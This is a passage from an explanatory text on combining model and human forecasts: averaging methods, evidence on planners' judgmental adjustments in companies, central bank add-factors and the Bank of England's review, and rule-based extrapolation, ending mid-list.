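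The geometric mean suits a series that the team has modeled on a logarithmic scale. It also gives equivalent results whether the series is measured in dollars per unit or units per dollar. For example, price forecasts of $16 and $4 per unit have an arithmetic mean of $10. In units per dollar, the forecasts are 0.0625 and 0.25, and their arithmetic mean of 0.156 corresponds to a price of $6.40. The geometric mean corresponds to $8 per unit in both cases.

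The arithmetic mean is the right average for estimating expected growth. If a quantity is equally likely to grow 16-fold or fourfold, its expected growth is tenfold, and a planner whose costs rise in proportion to it should budget for that. The further apart the forecasts are, the more the arithmetic mean exceeds the geometric mean. Forecasts of 100 and 1 have an arithmetic mean of 50.5, which mostly reflects the higher forecast, and a geometric mean of 10.

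### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

When both forecasts are full probability distributions, there are two common ways to combine them. One is to average the probabilities that the sources give to each outcome. The other is to average the quantiles, such as the value that each source thinks has a 10% chance of being too high. Suppose the person's median is fourfold growth, with an 80% range from 2.6 to 6.2, and the model's median is 16-fold growth, with an 80% range from 10.3 to 24.9. If both distributions are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale and the team averages the quantiles on that scale, the two methods give these results:

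| Method | Median | 80% range | Chance of growth between 6.2 and 10.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging quantiles | 8 | 5.1 to 12.5 | 53% |
| Averaging probabilities | 8 | 3.0 to 21.4 | 10% |

The quantile average puts most of its probability where both forecasts put little, and its 80% range excludes both of their medians. Quantile averaging makes sense if both forecasts describe the same process with some random error, so that the truth probably lies between them. Averaging probabilities makes sense if one forecast is roughly right and the other rests on a mistaken view of the situation, as when one assumes continued growth and the other assumes saturation.

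The COVID-19 studies averaged quantiles, which gives a range about as wide as the sources' ranges. If the sources' ranges are too narrow, the average usually will be too. In Bosse and colleagues' study, the crowd's 90% ranges for cases contained the outcome only 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. Averaging probabilities widens the range when the sources disagree, which gives some protection against overconfidence.

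A forecaster can combine two probabilities for a single event by averaging them or by taking the geometric mean of their odds. If a model gives the event a 1% chance and a person gives it 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%. The odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, and their geometric mean corresponds to a probability of about 9%. The geometric mean gives more weight to a forecast near 0% or 100%, which helps only if that confidence is justified.

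### How Epoch AI weighted AI timelines

Epoch AI reviewed forecasts of transformative or general AI, most of them made by 2022. Five came from explicit models, and five were judgments by individuals or groups. Eight staff members weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions and methods were to be essentially accurate, and each judgment by how well calibrated they thought the forecaster was on this question.

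| | Five models | Five judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Weighted average of probabilities | Weighted geometric mean of odds |
| Largest weight | 0.50, Cotra's "biological anchors" model | 0.40, the Samotsvety forecasting team |
| Chance by 2030 | 8% | 25% |
| Chance by 2050 | 27% | 57% |
| Median year | 2089 | 2045 |

Epoch AI averaged the models' probabilities because the models start from different assumptions. If each model's weight is the chance that its assumptions are right, the weighted sum is the overall probability of transformative AI. The human forecasts were meant to take everything into account, so Epoch AI pooled them as information about one question, using the geometric mean of odds.

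It did not merge the two groups into one forecast. Someone who gives an all-things-considered date may already have read the models, so averaging the groups could count the same evidence twice. Cotra, for instance, appears in both groups, through her model and through a personal forecast she derived from an updated version of it. The forecasts also used different definitions of the technology.

The weights were very subjective. Individual staff members gave the biological anchors model anything from 0.14 to 0.83. That model's median was 2052, while three of the other four had medians after 2100. Epoch AI warned that the combined dates were sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the method of averaging. The weights could not be based on past accuracy, because none of the models had forecast a comparable event before.

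### When both forecasts err in the same direction

An average helps most when the outcome falls between the two forecasts. Suppose the outcome is 100 and the forecasts are 80 and 140. Their errors are 20 and 40, but their average, 110, is off by only 10. If the forecasts are 80 and 60, the errors are still 20 and 40, but the average, 70, is off by 30. When both forecasts are on the same side of the outcome, the error of an equal-weights average is halfway between their errors, so the average can't be more accurate than the better forecast.

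Averaging reduces random error but does not remove a bias that both sources share. In the earlier example, the model and the person had typical errors of 1.0 and 1.2. If both are also too low by 1 on average, the typical error of the averaged forecast is √(0.79 + 1), or 1.34, compared with 1.41 for the model alone. The improvement is 5%, less than half of what it was without the bias. A correlation calculated in the usual way would not reveal the shared bias, because it measures only how errors vary around their averages.

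People and models often err in the same direction. In all six of McAndrew and colleagues' surveys on COVID-19 cases, the crowd's median and the models' median were either both too high or both too low. Adding the crowd's forecast could still help because its median was often closer to the outcome. In Bosse and colleagues' study, the crowd and all the models missed the turn from rising to falling cases in Germany in November 2020 and forecast far too many. Meng and colleagues found that experts and trend models had both underestimated progress in energy technologies in almost every case, so any average of the two would have underestimated it too.

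A team can check whether its two forecasts tend to miss in the same direction by counting how often past outcomes fell between them. If neither source is biased and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this should happen about 40% of the time. If it almost never happens, changing the weights will not help much. The team should instead correct both forecasts for their past bias, or look for a third source that uses different information.

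## Adjusting a model forecast by hand

In most companies, a planner reviews the model's forecast and then changes it. Forecasters call this change a judgmental adjustment, and economists who adjust a model's equations in this way call it an add-factor. Unlike averaging by a fixed formula, adjustment lets the planner respond to a special fact, such as a factory closure, but it also lets the planner act on a hunch. The best evidence on how well these adjustments work comes from demand forecasting, where companies forecast the sales of hundreds of products every month and researchers can compare the model's and the planner's forecasts with actual sales.

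### Four companies

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies: a retailer and three manufacturers, which made pharmaceuticals, food and household cleaning products. On average, adjustments improved accuracy at the three manufacturers. Larger adjustments tended to bring larger improvements, while smaller ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction.

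*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper on the same companies, reports how often each company changed its forecasts. Most of the 60,000 forecasts came from the retailer, whose planners changed only about 9% of them. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of theirs. The evidence on adjustments therefore comes from roughly 13,000 forecasts.

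Companies often judge each step of their forecasting by its forecast value added, the change in accuracy it produces. *FVA Critique and Commentaries* (2024) describes the aim as eliminating waste by evaluating each point where a person works on the forecast. The calculation usually starts from the no-change forecast. The table shows the results for the forecasts that the three manufacturers adjusted.

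| | Forecasts that planners raised | Forecasts that planners lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 4,013 | 3,392 |
| Mean percentage error, no change | 39.8% | 41.4% |
| Mean percentage error, model | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Mean percentage error, after adjustment | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Median percentage error, model | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| Median percentage error, after adjustment | 17.6% | 15.7% |
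| Adjustments in the wrong direction | 34% | 28% |

When planners raised the forecast, their adjustments erased nearly all of the model's improvement of about 11 points over a no-change forecast. When they lowered it, the model had done worse than a no-change forecast, and the adjustments cut the error by 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that the value added over both groups was 3.6 points. They also estimate that banning upward adjustments would have raised the gain to over 20 points, but that figure covers only the forecasts that planners lowered. Spread over all the adjusted forecasts, the gain is about 9 points.

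The mean errors also exaggerate the difference between upward and downward adjustments, because percentage errors penalize forecasts that are too high more than those that are too low. Measured by the median error, upward adjustments improved accuracy by 2.6 points and downward ones by 5 points. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, concluded that many existing error measures are generally unsuited to judging adjustments to product forecasts. The planners were still too optimistic by a measure that doesn't depend on percentage errors, since 66% of forecasts were too high after an upward adjustment, compared with 46% after a downward one.

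Large adjustments were more often in the right direction than small ones. When planners at the manufacturers raised a forecast by more than the typical amount, they were right about the direction 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller increases. For decreases, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin think that planners need some courage to make a big change, so they make one only when they have good information. Still, mean errors rose when Fildes and colleagues removed the smallest half of the adjustments from data they had held back. The better argument against small adjustments is the time they take. The pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

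At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the mean error from 32% to 65%. Its planners were often estimating how much stock to hold, which is deliberately more than the company expects to sell. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) describes an experiment on this confusion with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters. They tended to forecast too high during promotions when the company had a high target for keeping products in stock. The retailer's results are therefore poor evidence about planners' ability to forecast sales, but they show that adjustments can increase error when nobody defines the quantity to be forecast.

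### Evidence from more companies

The results from the three manufacturers were fairly favorable to adjustment. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analyzed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies with the same method. Adjustments typically reduced bias and error for only slightly more than half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward adjustments, particularly large ones, typically improved them. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Results also differed greatly between datasets. Fahimnia and colleagues give a range of 16.5% to 84.4% for the improvements in forecast value added, so a company can't assume that the average applies to its own planners.

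Adjusting a model's forecasts can become habitual. Franses and Legerstee (2009), in *Properties of expert adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts*, studied a pharmaceutical company whose experts in 37 countries changed about 90% of the model's forecasts, slightly more often upward than downward. The changes were largely predictable, and an expert's own previous adjustment had about three times as much weight in predicting the next one as the model's past errors did. If a formula can predict an adjustment from earlier ones, most of that adjustment can't be a response to new information.

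A follow-up, *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (Franses and Legerstee, 2010), found that the experts' forecasts were at best as good as the model's and more often worse. The experts had given too much weight to their own contribution.

Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016) used the same company's data in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?* They scored each adjustment with a simple ratio:

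ratio = (adjusted forecast − model forecast)/(outcome − model forecast)

If the model forecasts 100, the planner changes it to 110, and sales are 120, the ratio is 0.5 because the planner made half the change needed. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and anything between 0 and 2 reduces the error. A negative ratio means the planner moved the forecast the wrong way, and a ratio above 2 means the planner moved it the right way but so far that the error grew. Of more than 18,000 adjustments, 49% reduced the error. A quarter had a ratio below −1 or above 3, which Petropoulos and colleagues call big losses.

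The ratio can make a trivial mistake look serious. If the model forecasts 100, the planner says 105 and sales are 101, the ratio is 5, although the planner missed by only 4 units. A better summary is that the adjusted forecasts had errors about 2% larger than the model's on average, even though the experts had put a great deal of work into them.

### How adjustments do harm

One cause is the tendency to see patterns in noise. Planners can think of an explanation for almost any movement in a sales graph, and having one makes them confident that they can predict the next movement. Fildes and Goodwin repeat an example from December 2003, when the price of US Treasury bonds rose after the capture of Saddam Hussein and fell half an hour later. Bloomberg News used the capture to explain both movements. In the companies' review meetings, managers examined the latest sales closely and often ignored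 older data. Some had fitted the statistical model to only the last six months, which weakened the forecast before they adjusted it.

Optimism is a second cause, and colleagues in sales and marketing often encourage it. At the manufacturers, 33% of the adjustments that followed a wrong-direction adjustment were also in the wrong direction, about the same as the overall rate. For upward adjustments the figure was 43%. Planners should seldom be wrong two months in a row if upward adjustments go wrong because promotions work but take effect a month late.

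Planners can also count the same information twice. Suppose battery prices have been falling for three years because factories have grown larger. A trend model fitted to those prices already includes this effect, so an engineer who lowers the forecast for the same reason is adding it again. Double counting can also happen when two departments report the same promotion. Estimating the effect of each piece of information separately would have exposed the overlap, but none of the four companies did this.

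The last error is also a poor guide, because a single month's error is mostly noise and seldom justifies a change. Yet Fildes and Goodwin (2024), in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, list a large error in the previous forecast among the things that prompt planners to intervene. After a big loss, the pharmaceutical experts made a very large adjustment 30% of the time, compared with 23% after other results. They also tended to repeat the direction that had just failed, so an expert who had forecast far too high was likely to push the next forecast up as well. The very large adjustments that followed big losses produced errors a third larger than the model's.

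Petropoulos and colleagues suspect that the experts relied on bad information and discounted the evidence against it. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern may be that some products have accurate models, and an expert who keeps overriding an accurate model will keep recording big losses. The data fit this explanation too, since the model's errors were smaller than usual after two big losses in a row.

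Even a planner with real information can make a forecast worse. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) explain why in an appendix to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts stores. Let *e* be the typical size of the model's error, *s* the typical size of the adjustment, and *r* the correlation between the adjustment and the correction that the forecast needed. If neither source is biased, the variance of the error after adjustment is

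*e*² + *s*² − 2*res*

The middle term is the noise that the adjustment adds, and the last term is the benefit of the planner's information. The adjustment helps only if *r* is greater than *s*/(2*e*). If the planner's changes are half as large as the model's typical error, the correlation must be above 0.25. If they are as large as the typical error, it must be above 0.5, and if they are twice as large, no correlation is high enough.

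The formula also gives the best size for an adjustment, which is the planner's proposed change multiplied by *re*/*s*. Suppose the changes are as large as the model's typical error and *r* is 0.4. Making them in full raises the typical error by about 10%, while making 40% of each change lowers it by about 8%. *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) likewise reports that giving the experts' adjustments less weight improved accuracy. At the three manufacturers, halving the upward adjustments cut the mean error on held-out data from 42.5% to 38.1%, but halving the downward ones raised it because many were already too small.

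### Controls on adjustment

Small changes in procedure can reduce some of these habits. In *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment*, Goodwin tested three. One kept the statistical forecast unless the participant explicitly asked to change it. Another required participants to record a reason for each change. Both led people to make better use of the statistical forecast and improved accuracy. The third, which asked for the size of the adjustment instead of a revised forecast, was less successful.

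Companies have found it hard to keep useful records of why they adjust forecasts. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they recorded their reasons, but none of the four companies Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. Three had software with a field for notes, but planners used it so irregularly that they could not explain their past adjustments from it. Fildes and colleagues suggest having planners choose a reason from a standard list, so the company can later check which kinds of reason led to better forecasts. Since people easily invent reasons, the record should also include a fact that a colleague can verify.

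The order in which forecasts are reviewed can also matter. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, because they later tire and feel that they have done enough. For this reason, OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, a textbook chapter, advises starting with the most important products. It also notes that adjusting a forecast makes people feel it is their own, a motive unrelated to accuracy that may be stronger in those who distrust algorithms.

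A company that can't change its planners' habits can correct their forecasts instead. The 2025 analysis of six studies found that a procedure for removing bias made adjusted forecasts more accurate. But Fildes and colleagues warned in 2006 that planners who know a formula will change their numbers may put in less effort, or may distort their forecasts to offset the correction.

### From monthly sales to fast-growing technology

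The companies' planners mostly forecast one month ahead, for products with a sales history, and saw the results soon afterward. Someone who forecasts the price of solar modules in 2035 has a few dozen yearly observations and will wait years for an outcome, which leaves even less chance to learn which adjustments work. Noise and double counting do not depend on the product, so they should be at least as troublesome in technology forecasts.

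The warning against upward adjustments applies less well to technology forecasts. Product planners had colleagues who wanted high sales figures, and their forecasts were too high. Forecasts of AI progress and of falling energy costs have more often underestimated change. A technology forecaster should therefore ask which way similar forecasts have erred and who benefits from a high or low number. In some fields, forecasts will still tend to be too optimistic. For example, Australia's Tourism Forecasting Committee, made up of officials and people from the industry, adjusted model forecasts of domestic tourism by consensus in two rounds, and its published forecasts were too high, especially for the long run.

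How much adjustment helps is also uncertain, because the models in the company studies were often poor. At the retailer and the food manufacturer, the no-change forecast performed strongly against the companies' software, so planners had some obvious errors to fix. A well-built trend forecast would leave them fewer. But when a technology is changing quickly, people have more opportunities to know something the data don't yet show. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, think that judgment can be extremely valuable when a disruptive change makes a model's fixed parameters obsolete.

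The spare-parts experiment gives the most direct evidence on growth. Kesavan and colleagues compared parts whose forecasts merchants could override with parts that the company left to the algorithm. For 521 parts in the growth stage, the mean squared error was 5.98 with the algorithm alone and 2.35 with the merchants' changes. For nearly 17,000 established parts, the error was almost the same, at 2.26 with the algorithm alone and 2.25 with the changes. The merchants' changes raised profit by 4.92% on average across the experiment, though Kesavan and colleagues caution that better accuracy need not mean higher profit. The figure for growth parts is imprecise because the sample was small, and a spare part with rising sales is very different from a technology that doubles every few months. Still, the results suggest that adjustment is most useful where the model has the least relevant history.

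Two smaller findings support the same conclusion. At the pharmaceutical company, adjusted forecasts were less accurate than the model's at every range, but the difference was smallest for the most distant months. At the three manufacturers, adjustments that followed the latest movement in sales reduced the median error by 6 to 12 points, while those that went against it made little difference. These records don't support flattening a technology trend merely because it looks steep.

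### A test for an adjustment

Before changing a model's forecast, a planner should be able to state in writing what the new fact is, which way and how far it moves the forecast, and how the team will score the change. Suppose a power company's trend model forecasts 10,000 home battery installations next year, but a planner wants a lower figure because a subsidy ends in June.

**What is the new fact?** The government has published the date the subsidy ends, and the model contains no data on subsidies. "Growth can't go on like this" would not answer the question, because it contains no new fact. The planner also checks whether the subsidy's end date has already affected the series. If households began rushing to install batteries last autumn, the trend includes part of that rush, which also makes its forecast too high.

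The planner writes down the direction of the adjustment before working out a number. Here the adjustment is upward before June, as people hurry to qualify, and downward afterward.

To decide the size of an adjustment, the planner estimates each effect separately, preferably from a similar event. For example, when a subsidy ended in a neighboring region, installations rose 10% above trend in its last half-year and fell 40% below trend in the next. If the planner's own subsidy ends mid-year and the model expects 5,000 installations in each half, these effects are +500 and −2,000, which lowers the year's forecast from 10,000 to 8,500. If the planner's past adjustments have usually been too large, the team should shrink this one by the same proportion.

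To score the adjustment, the team saves both forecasts and sets a date for comparing them with the outcome. Suppose the model forecasts that households will install 10,000 batteries and the planner lowers this to 8,500. If households install 8,800, the model missed by 1,200 and the planner by 300. If they install 9,600, the planner was right to lower the forecast but missed by 1,100, while the model missed by 400. For a quantity that could grow severalfold, the team should instead compare the logarithms of the forecasts and the outcome.

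A single result is weak evidence of a planner's skill. If each adjustment were equally likely to help or hurt, and the results were independent, at least 15 out of 20 would help about 2% of the time. A technology team that makes one adjustment a year would need 20 years to build a record that long, so it should score adjustments across many series and include shorter-range forecasts.

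## How central banks adjust their economic models

A central bank forecasts inflation, output and unemployment with a model made of many linked equations. Its economists adjust the results, as company planners do, but instead of changing the final number, they often add a term called an add-factor to one equation. The model then calculates how that change affects the rest of the forecast.

### Adding to an equation

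Take a simple equation for wages, with all figures in percent:

wage growth = 2 + 0.5 × last year's inflation + add-factor

If inflation was 2% last year and the add-factor is zero, the equation forecasts wage growth of 3%. An economist who hears that employers are planning larger raises might set the add-factor to 1, which lifts the forecast to 4%.

A second equation shows how the change spreads:

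inflation = 0.5 + 0.5 × wage growth

Higher wage growth now raises this year's inflation, which raises next year's wage growth, and so on.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage growth, no add-factor | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Inflation, no add-factor | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Wage growth, add-factor of 1 in year 1 only | 4.00 | 3.25 | 3.06 |
| Inflation, add-factor of 1 in year 1 only | 2.50 | 2.13 | 2.03 |
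| Wage growth, add-factor of 1 every year | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4.31 |
| Inflation, add-factor of 1 every year | 2.50 | 2.63 | 2.66 |

A one-year add-factor has almost no effect by the third year. If the economist leaves the 1-point add-factor in place, wage growth settles at 4.33%, which is 1.33 points higher than without it. A full-sized model would also carry the change into spending, jobs and interest rates. An economist who only typed in a new wage forecast would leave the inflation forecast unchanged, even though inflation depends on wages.

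### Outside news and recurring errors

Bank of England economists Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026) say in *Learning from forecast errors* that judgment matters most when forecasters know of events that the data don't yet show, or when they need to correct a known weakness in a model. These two cases call for different add-factors.

Suppose the government announces a sales-tax rise that will push up the average price by 1%. The economist adds 1 percentage point to the inflation equation for one year, then removes it because the tax keeps prices higher but doesn't push them up further. Both the size and the end date of this add-factor come from the announcement. In the example model, the addition would also raise wage growth by half a point the following year, so the economist has to decide whether workers would really get raises to cover the tax.

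Now suppose the wage equation's forecasts have been about 1 point too low for four quarters and nobody knows why. The economist can add 1 point to the next forecast, but has no obvious date for removing the adjustment. A fixed rule could instead carry forward, for example, half of the latest error, then a quarter, then an eighth. Judgment is worth the extra effort only if it produces more accurate forecasts than such a rule.

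Forecasters can also leave out useful news that they have. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke (2024) describes a case from February 2021. By convention, the Bank's forecast assumed only government policies that had already been announced. It therefore left out an extension of the UK's furlough scheme that most people expected and the government announced shortly afterward. Unemployment was lower than the Bank had forecast.

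### Rerunning models without the adjustments

*Evaluating the role judgment plays in forecast accuracy* (1993) describes published economic forecasts as reflecting the forecaster's judgment to a great extent, not just the model's output. To find out whether the judgment helps, a researcher needs the forecast the same model would have produced without it.

McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, obtained both versions from four prominent forecasters and published the comparison in 1990. The unadjusted versions already included a correction for recent errors by a fixed rule, so the comparison measured what the forecasters' judgment added to that rule. The table shows how often the adjusted forecast was the more accurate one. (GNP, or gross national product, was then the usual measure of US output.)

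| Variable | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead | Eight quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term interest rates | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| Consumer prices | 76% | 72% | 61% |
| Exports | 63% | 47% | 30% |
| Unemployment rate | 60% | 48% | 50% |
| GNP price index | 59% | 72% | 85% |
| Real GNP | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Imports | 36% | 28% | 44% |
| All 21 variables | 62% | 57% | 58% |

The one-quarter-ahead results cover 841 forecasts. Adjustment also lowered the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses, in 54 of 71 combinations of forecaster and variable. A few large misses therefore did not cancel out the many improvements. At eight quarters ahead, adjustment lowered this error in 45 of 71 combinations.

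Adjustments helped most with interest rates, probably because the models ran on quarterly data while the economists could look up the latest rate. Adjustments made import forecasts worse, and economists had few reliable current figures for imports. Access to recent data doesn't explain every result, though, because adjustments also improved 74% of one-quarter forecasts of corporate profits, for which the data arrive late.

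The decline at longer horizons came entirely from two of the four forecasters. One of them improved 68% of one-quarter forecasts but only 33% of eight-quarter forecasts, while one of the other two went from 55% to 64%. The long-range figures, including the 85% for the GNP price index, are weaker evidence than they appear, because all the forecasts came from a three-year period and each forecaster had only four to six eight-quarter results per variable, with overlapping periods.

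Like company planners, the economists tended to adjust too much. In the one-quarter forecasts, 26% of adjustments went in the wrong direction, and 11% went in the right direction but so far that they increased the error. Another 17% overshot but still reduced the error. A smaller change would have been better in all these cases, or 54% of the time. McNees also estimated the best fixed weight for each forecaster's adjustments to each variable. A weight below 1 means that the forecaster should have made only part of each change. By a lenient statistical test, 32 weights were below 1 and 13 were above 1.

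He also compared four sets of adjusted forecasts, not all from the same forecasters, with forecasts from three models whose builders made no adjustments. The adjusted forecasts had errors 13% to 16% smaller on average, but the underlying models also differed, so judgment may not be the reason. One of the unadjusted models, a purely statistical one, predicted unemployment five to eight quarters ahead more accurately than the adjusted forecasts did. The same model had the best forecasts of business investment in the early 1980s and the worst in the late 1980s, so a few years of good forecasts are weak evidence that a model is reliable.

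### How much comes from knowing the current quarter

Central bank staff see a lot of information about the current quarter before the official figures appear, which could explain much of their advantage over a model. Abiry and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of inflation forecasts by the US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England since 2000. All three banks had been relatively accurate compared with outside forecasters, particularly at short range. This fits the explanation but can't confirm it for the Federal Reserve's staff, because outside forecasters also follow the latest data and use judgment.

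A better test is to give a model the staff's own estimate of the current state of the economy, then compare the accuracy of the model's and the staff's forecasts for the following years. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) comes close to this. It compares the Bank's forecasts from 2015 to 2025 with those of COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model, run without judgment. For forecasts a year or more ahead, COMPASS started from the staff's near-term estimates, but its current-quarter forecasts did not use them. The table shows the model's error divided by the Bank's, so a figure above 1 means the Bank was more accurate.

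| | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| GDP growth | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The Bank's staff forecast inflation much better than COMPASS in the current quarter, but they had no advantage a year ahead once the model was given the same starting point. For GDP growth, they kept some of their advantage a year ahead, in a period that includes the pandemic. Wages were the exception, as the staff forecast them far better than COMPASS a year ahead. Some of that advantage may come from the other models the Bank uses to forecast wages, rather than from judgment.

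The comparison is a little unfair to the staff, because COMPASS benefited from hindsight. The Bank estimated the model's parameters using only the data available at each date, but it tested a 2025 version that treats energy prices better. The Bank developed that treatment after the energy shock of 2022, so the staff could not have used it in 2021. The comparison also suggests that repairing a model can make some judgment unnecessary.

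Central banks do not always know the present better than a model does, either. A simple model that used only past unemployment had current-quarter errors about 30% as large as the Bank's. The Bank's errors were larger partly because the end date of the furlough scheme kept changing.

### What Bernanke found

The Bank of England commissioned Bernanke's review in 2023, after inflation had risen far above its forecasts. Each quarter, the Bank's staff updated the previous forecast with new data. Members of the Monetary Policy Committee, the nine people who set UK interest rates, then added their own judgments, usually on top of those from earlier rounds.

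Many of these judgments made up for known faults in COMPASS. Its forecasts tended to return inflation to the 2% target too quickly, and it had no detailed energy or financial sector. Committee members also believed that high inflation was raising wages by more, and for longer, than the Bank's models implied, so they changed the inflation and wage forecasts.

Bernanke thought judgment should remain central to the forecast, but he worried about judgments that stayed in place without anyone re-examining them. A continuing need for such adjustments, he wrote, "may be a symptom of problems with the models", or of a mistaken view of the economy. The Bank's staff had little time to fix the models because they were always busy with the next forecast, and outdated software made each forecast take longer.

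These habits do not explain most of the Bank's error in forecasting inflation. From spring 2021 to autumn 2023, the root mean squared error of the Bank's one-year inflation forecasts was 4.60 percentage points, compared with 4.67 for the average of outside forecasters. The Bank later estimated that unexpected energy prices caused about half of the largest error in its August 2021 forecast. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found that the Bank's inflation forecasts had remained accurate relative to common benchmarks.

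The later errors are harder to excuse because the Bank of England's medium-term forecasts of inflation and wages were repeatedly too low after 2022. In *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) argue that slow reactions contributed to the errors, along with unpredictable shocks. They show that a run of large and growing errors in the same direction contains the information needed to estimate the new trend. Other forecasters also missed the surge in inflation, so the Bank could have matched its benchmarks and still reacted too slowly.

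A permanent correction would have been risky. The Bank's two-year-ahead forecasts of wage growth were 0.8 percentage points too high on average in 2015–19 and 3.1 points too low in 2022–25. If the staff had responded to the first period by subtracting 0.8 points from later forecasts, those for the second period would have been 3.9 points too low on average. To do better, they would have needed to understand why wages had changed.

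### What the Bank has changed since

The Bank accepted all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. *Managing the present, shaping the future* (Lombardelli, 2024) set out a plan to give the staff a larger role in the main forecast and to publish alternative scenarios. The main forecast, which used to represent the Committee's "best collective judgement", is now a staff proposal that a majority of the Committee considers a reasonable baseline. The Bank has also released the software it uses to evaluate forecasts, so outsiders can check the results.

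In April 2026, during another energy shock, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. Two months later, Taylor (2026), a member of the Committee, explained in *Central reservations* how the old process had created adjustments that were hard to see. Taylor traces the problem to the assumption that interest rates would follow the path implied by financial markets, which was higher than the rates investors actually expected because it included compensation for risk. In COMPASS, rates that high would push inflation below 2% in the second and third years, yet the published forecasts had it close to 2%. COMPASS could reproduce those forecasts only by assuming extra demand in the economy, an assumption the Committee had not always made explicitly. The extra demand never appeared, and from February 2025 to February 2026 the forecast errors were persistently in one direction.

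This extra demand was in effect a hidden add-factor. Anyone with access to a model can look for hidden add-factors by calculating how much must be added to each equation to match the published figures. In the two-equation example, wage growth of 3% implies inflation of 2%. If the bank publishes wage growth of 3% and inflation of 2.5%, the inflation forecast contains an add-factor of 0.5 percentage points, even if nobody recorded it.

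Taylor says the staff have stopped patching old assumptions and are rebuilding the models from first principles, but that this work is unfinished. He wants a version of COMPASS with a better model of the labor market. Nobody can yet tell whether the new process is more accurate, because the Bank's evaluation covers forecasts only up to August 2025.

### Keeping track of adjustments to a technology model

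Technology forecasters can avoid the Bank's problem of accumulated judgments by starting each round from the unadjusted model, not from their last published forecast, and then restoring only the adjustments that someone can still justify. Their written record of each adjustment should include the equation it applies to and an end date.

Along with the unadjusted and published forecasts, the team should save a version that restarts the model from the best estimate of the present. Suppose battery packs cost $100 per kilowatt-hour last year and a model forecasts a 10% fall each year, to $90 this year and $81 next year. Suppliers' quotes show that the price has already reached $80, so the restarted model forecasts $72. The team also expects a cheaper battery chemistry and publishes $68. If the price turns out to be $73, the errors are:

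| Forecast for next year | Price | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted model | $81 | $8 |
| Model restarted from the current price | $72 | $1 |
| Published forecast | $68 | $5 |

The published forecast beat the unadjusted model only because the team knew the current price, and its judgment about the new chemistry made the forecast worse. A team that saved only those two forecasts would wrongly conclude that its judgment about the chemistry had helped. Over many forecasts, records that separate the two adjustments would show which kind of knowledge is worth acquiring.

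If a model needs the same correction every time, the team should try to repair it. Suppose its unadjusted one-year forecasts of battery prices have been too high five years in a row. If errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, five in the same direction would happen one time in 16. For technology costs, such a run is weaker evidence of a fault in the model, because years of unusually fast progress tend to come together, as Farmer and Lafond found. The run is still reason enough to look for a missing cause, refit the model and test it on data left out of the fit. If the repaired model passes, the team should then delete the old add-factor, or the forecast will count the same effect twice.

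## Choosing the extrapolation by rules about causes

In rule-based forecasting, an analyst applies judgment before the forecast is produced, by describing the data series. If-then rules then determine from that description how far to extend the trend. Collopy and Armstrong (1992), in *Rule-Based Forecasting*, built such a system with 99 rules and 18 features of a series. Central bank economists, by contrast, usually apply their judgment after a model has produced a forecast.

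They took most of the rules from five forecasting experts, including Armstrong, who thought aloud while working on six series. A survey of 49 researchers and practitioners had been less useful. When asked whether simple models forecast very random series better than sophisticated ones, 44% had no opinion and the rest disagreed.

The computer works out some features of the data, such as the direction of the long-term trend. The analyst codes others by looking at a graph or using knowledge of the subject. The system then combines four simple extrapolations. One is the no-change forecast, and another is a straight line through all the data, which captures the long-term trend. The other two, Holt's and Brown's versions of exponential smoothing, give more weight to recent data and so follow the recent trend. If the analyst expects percentage growth, the system first converts the data to logarithms.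 It builds separate models for the short and long range, and gradually shifts weight from the short-range model to the long-range one over six years.

In the short-range model, the straight line starts with 20% of the weight on the trend and each smoothing method with 40%. The no-change forecast starts with nothing. Other rules then alter the data or the weights:

- If the recent and long-term trends point in different directions, or if both run against the expected causes, add 15 percentage points to the weight on no change.
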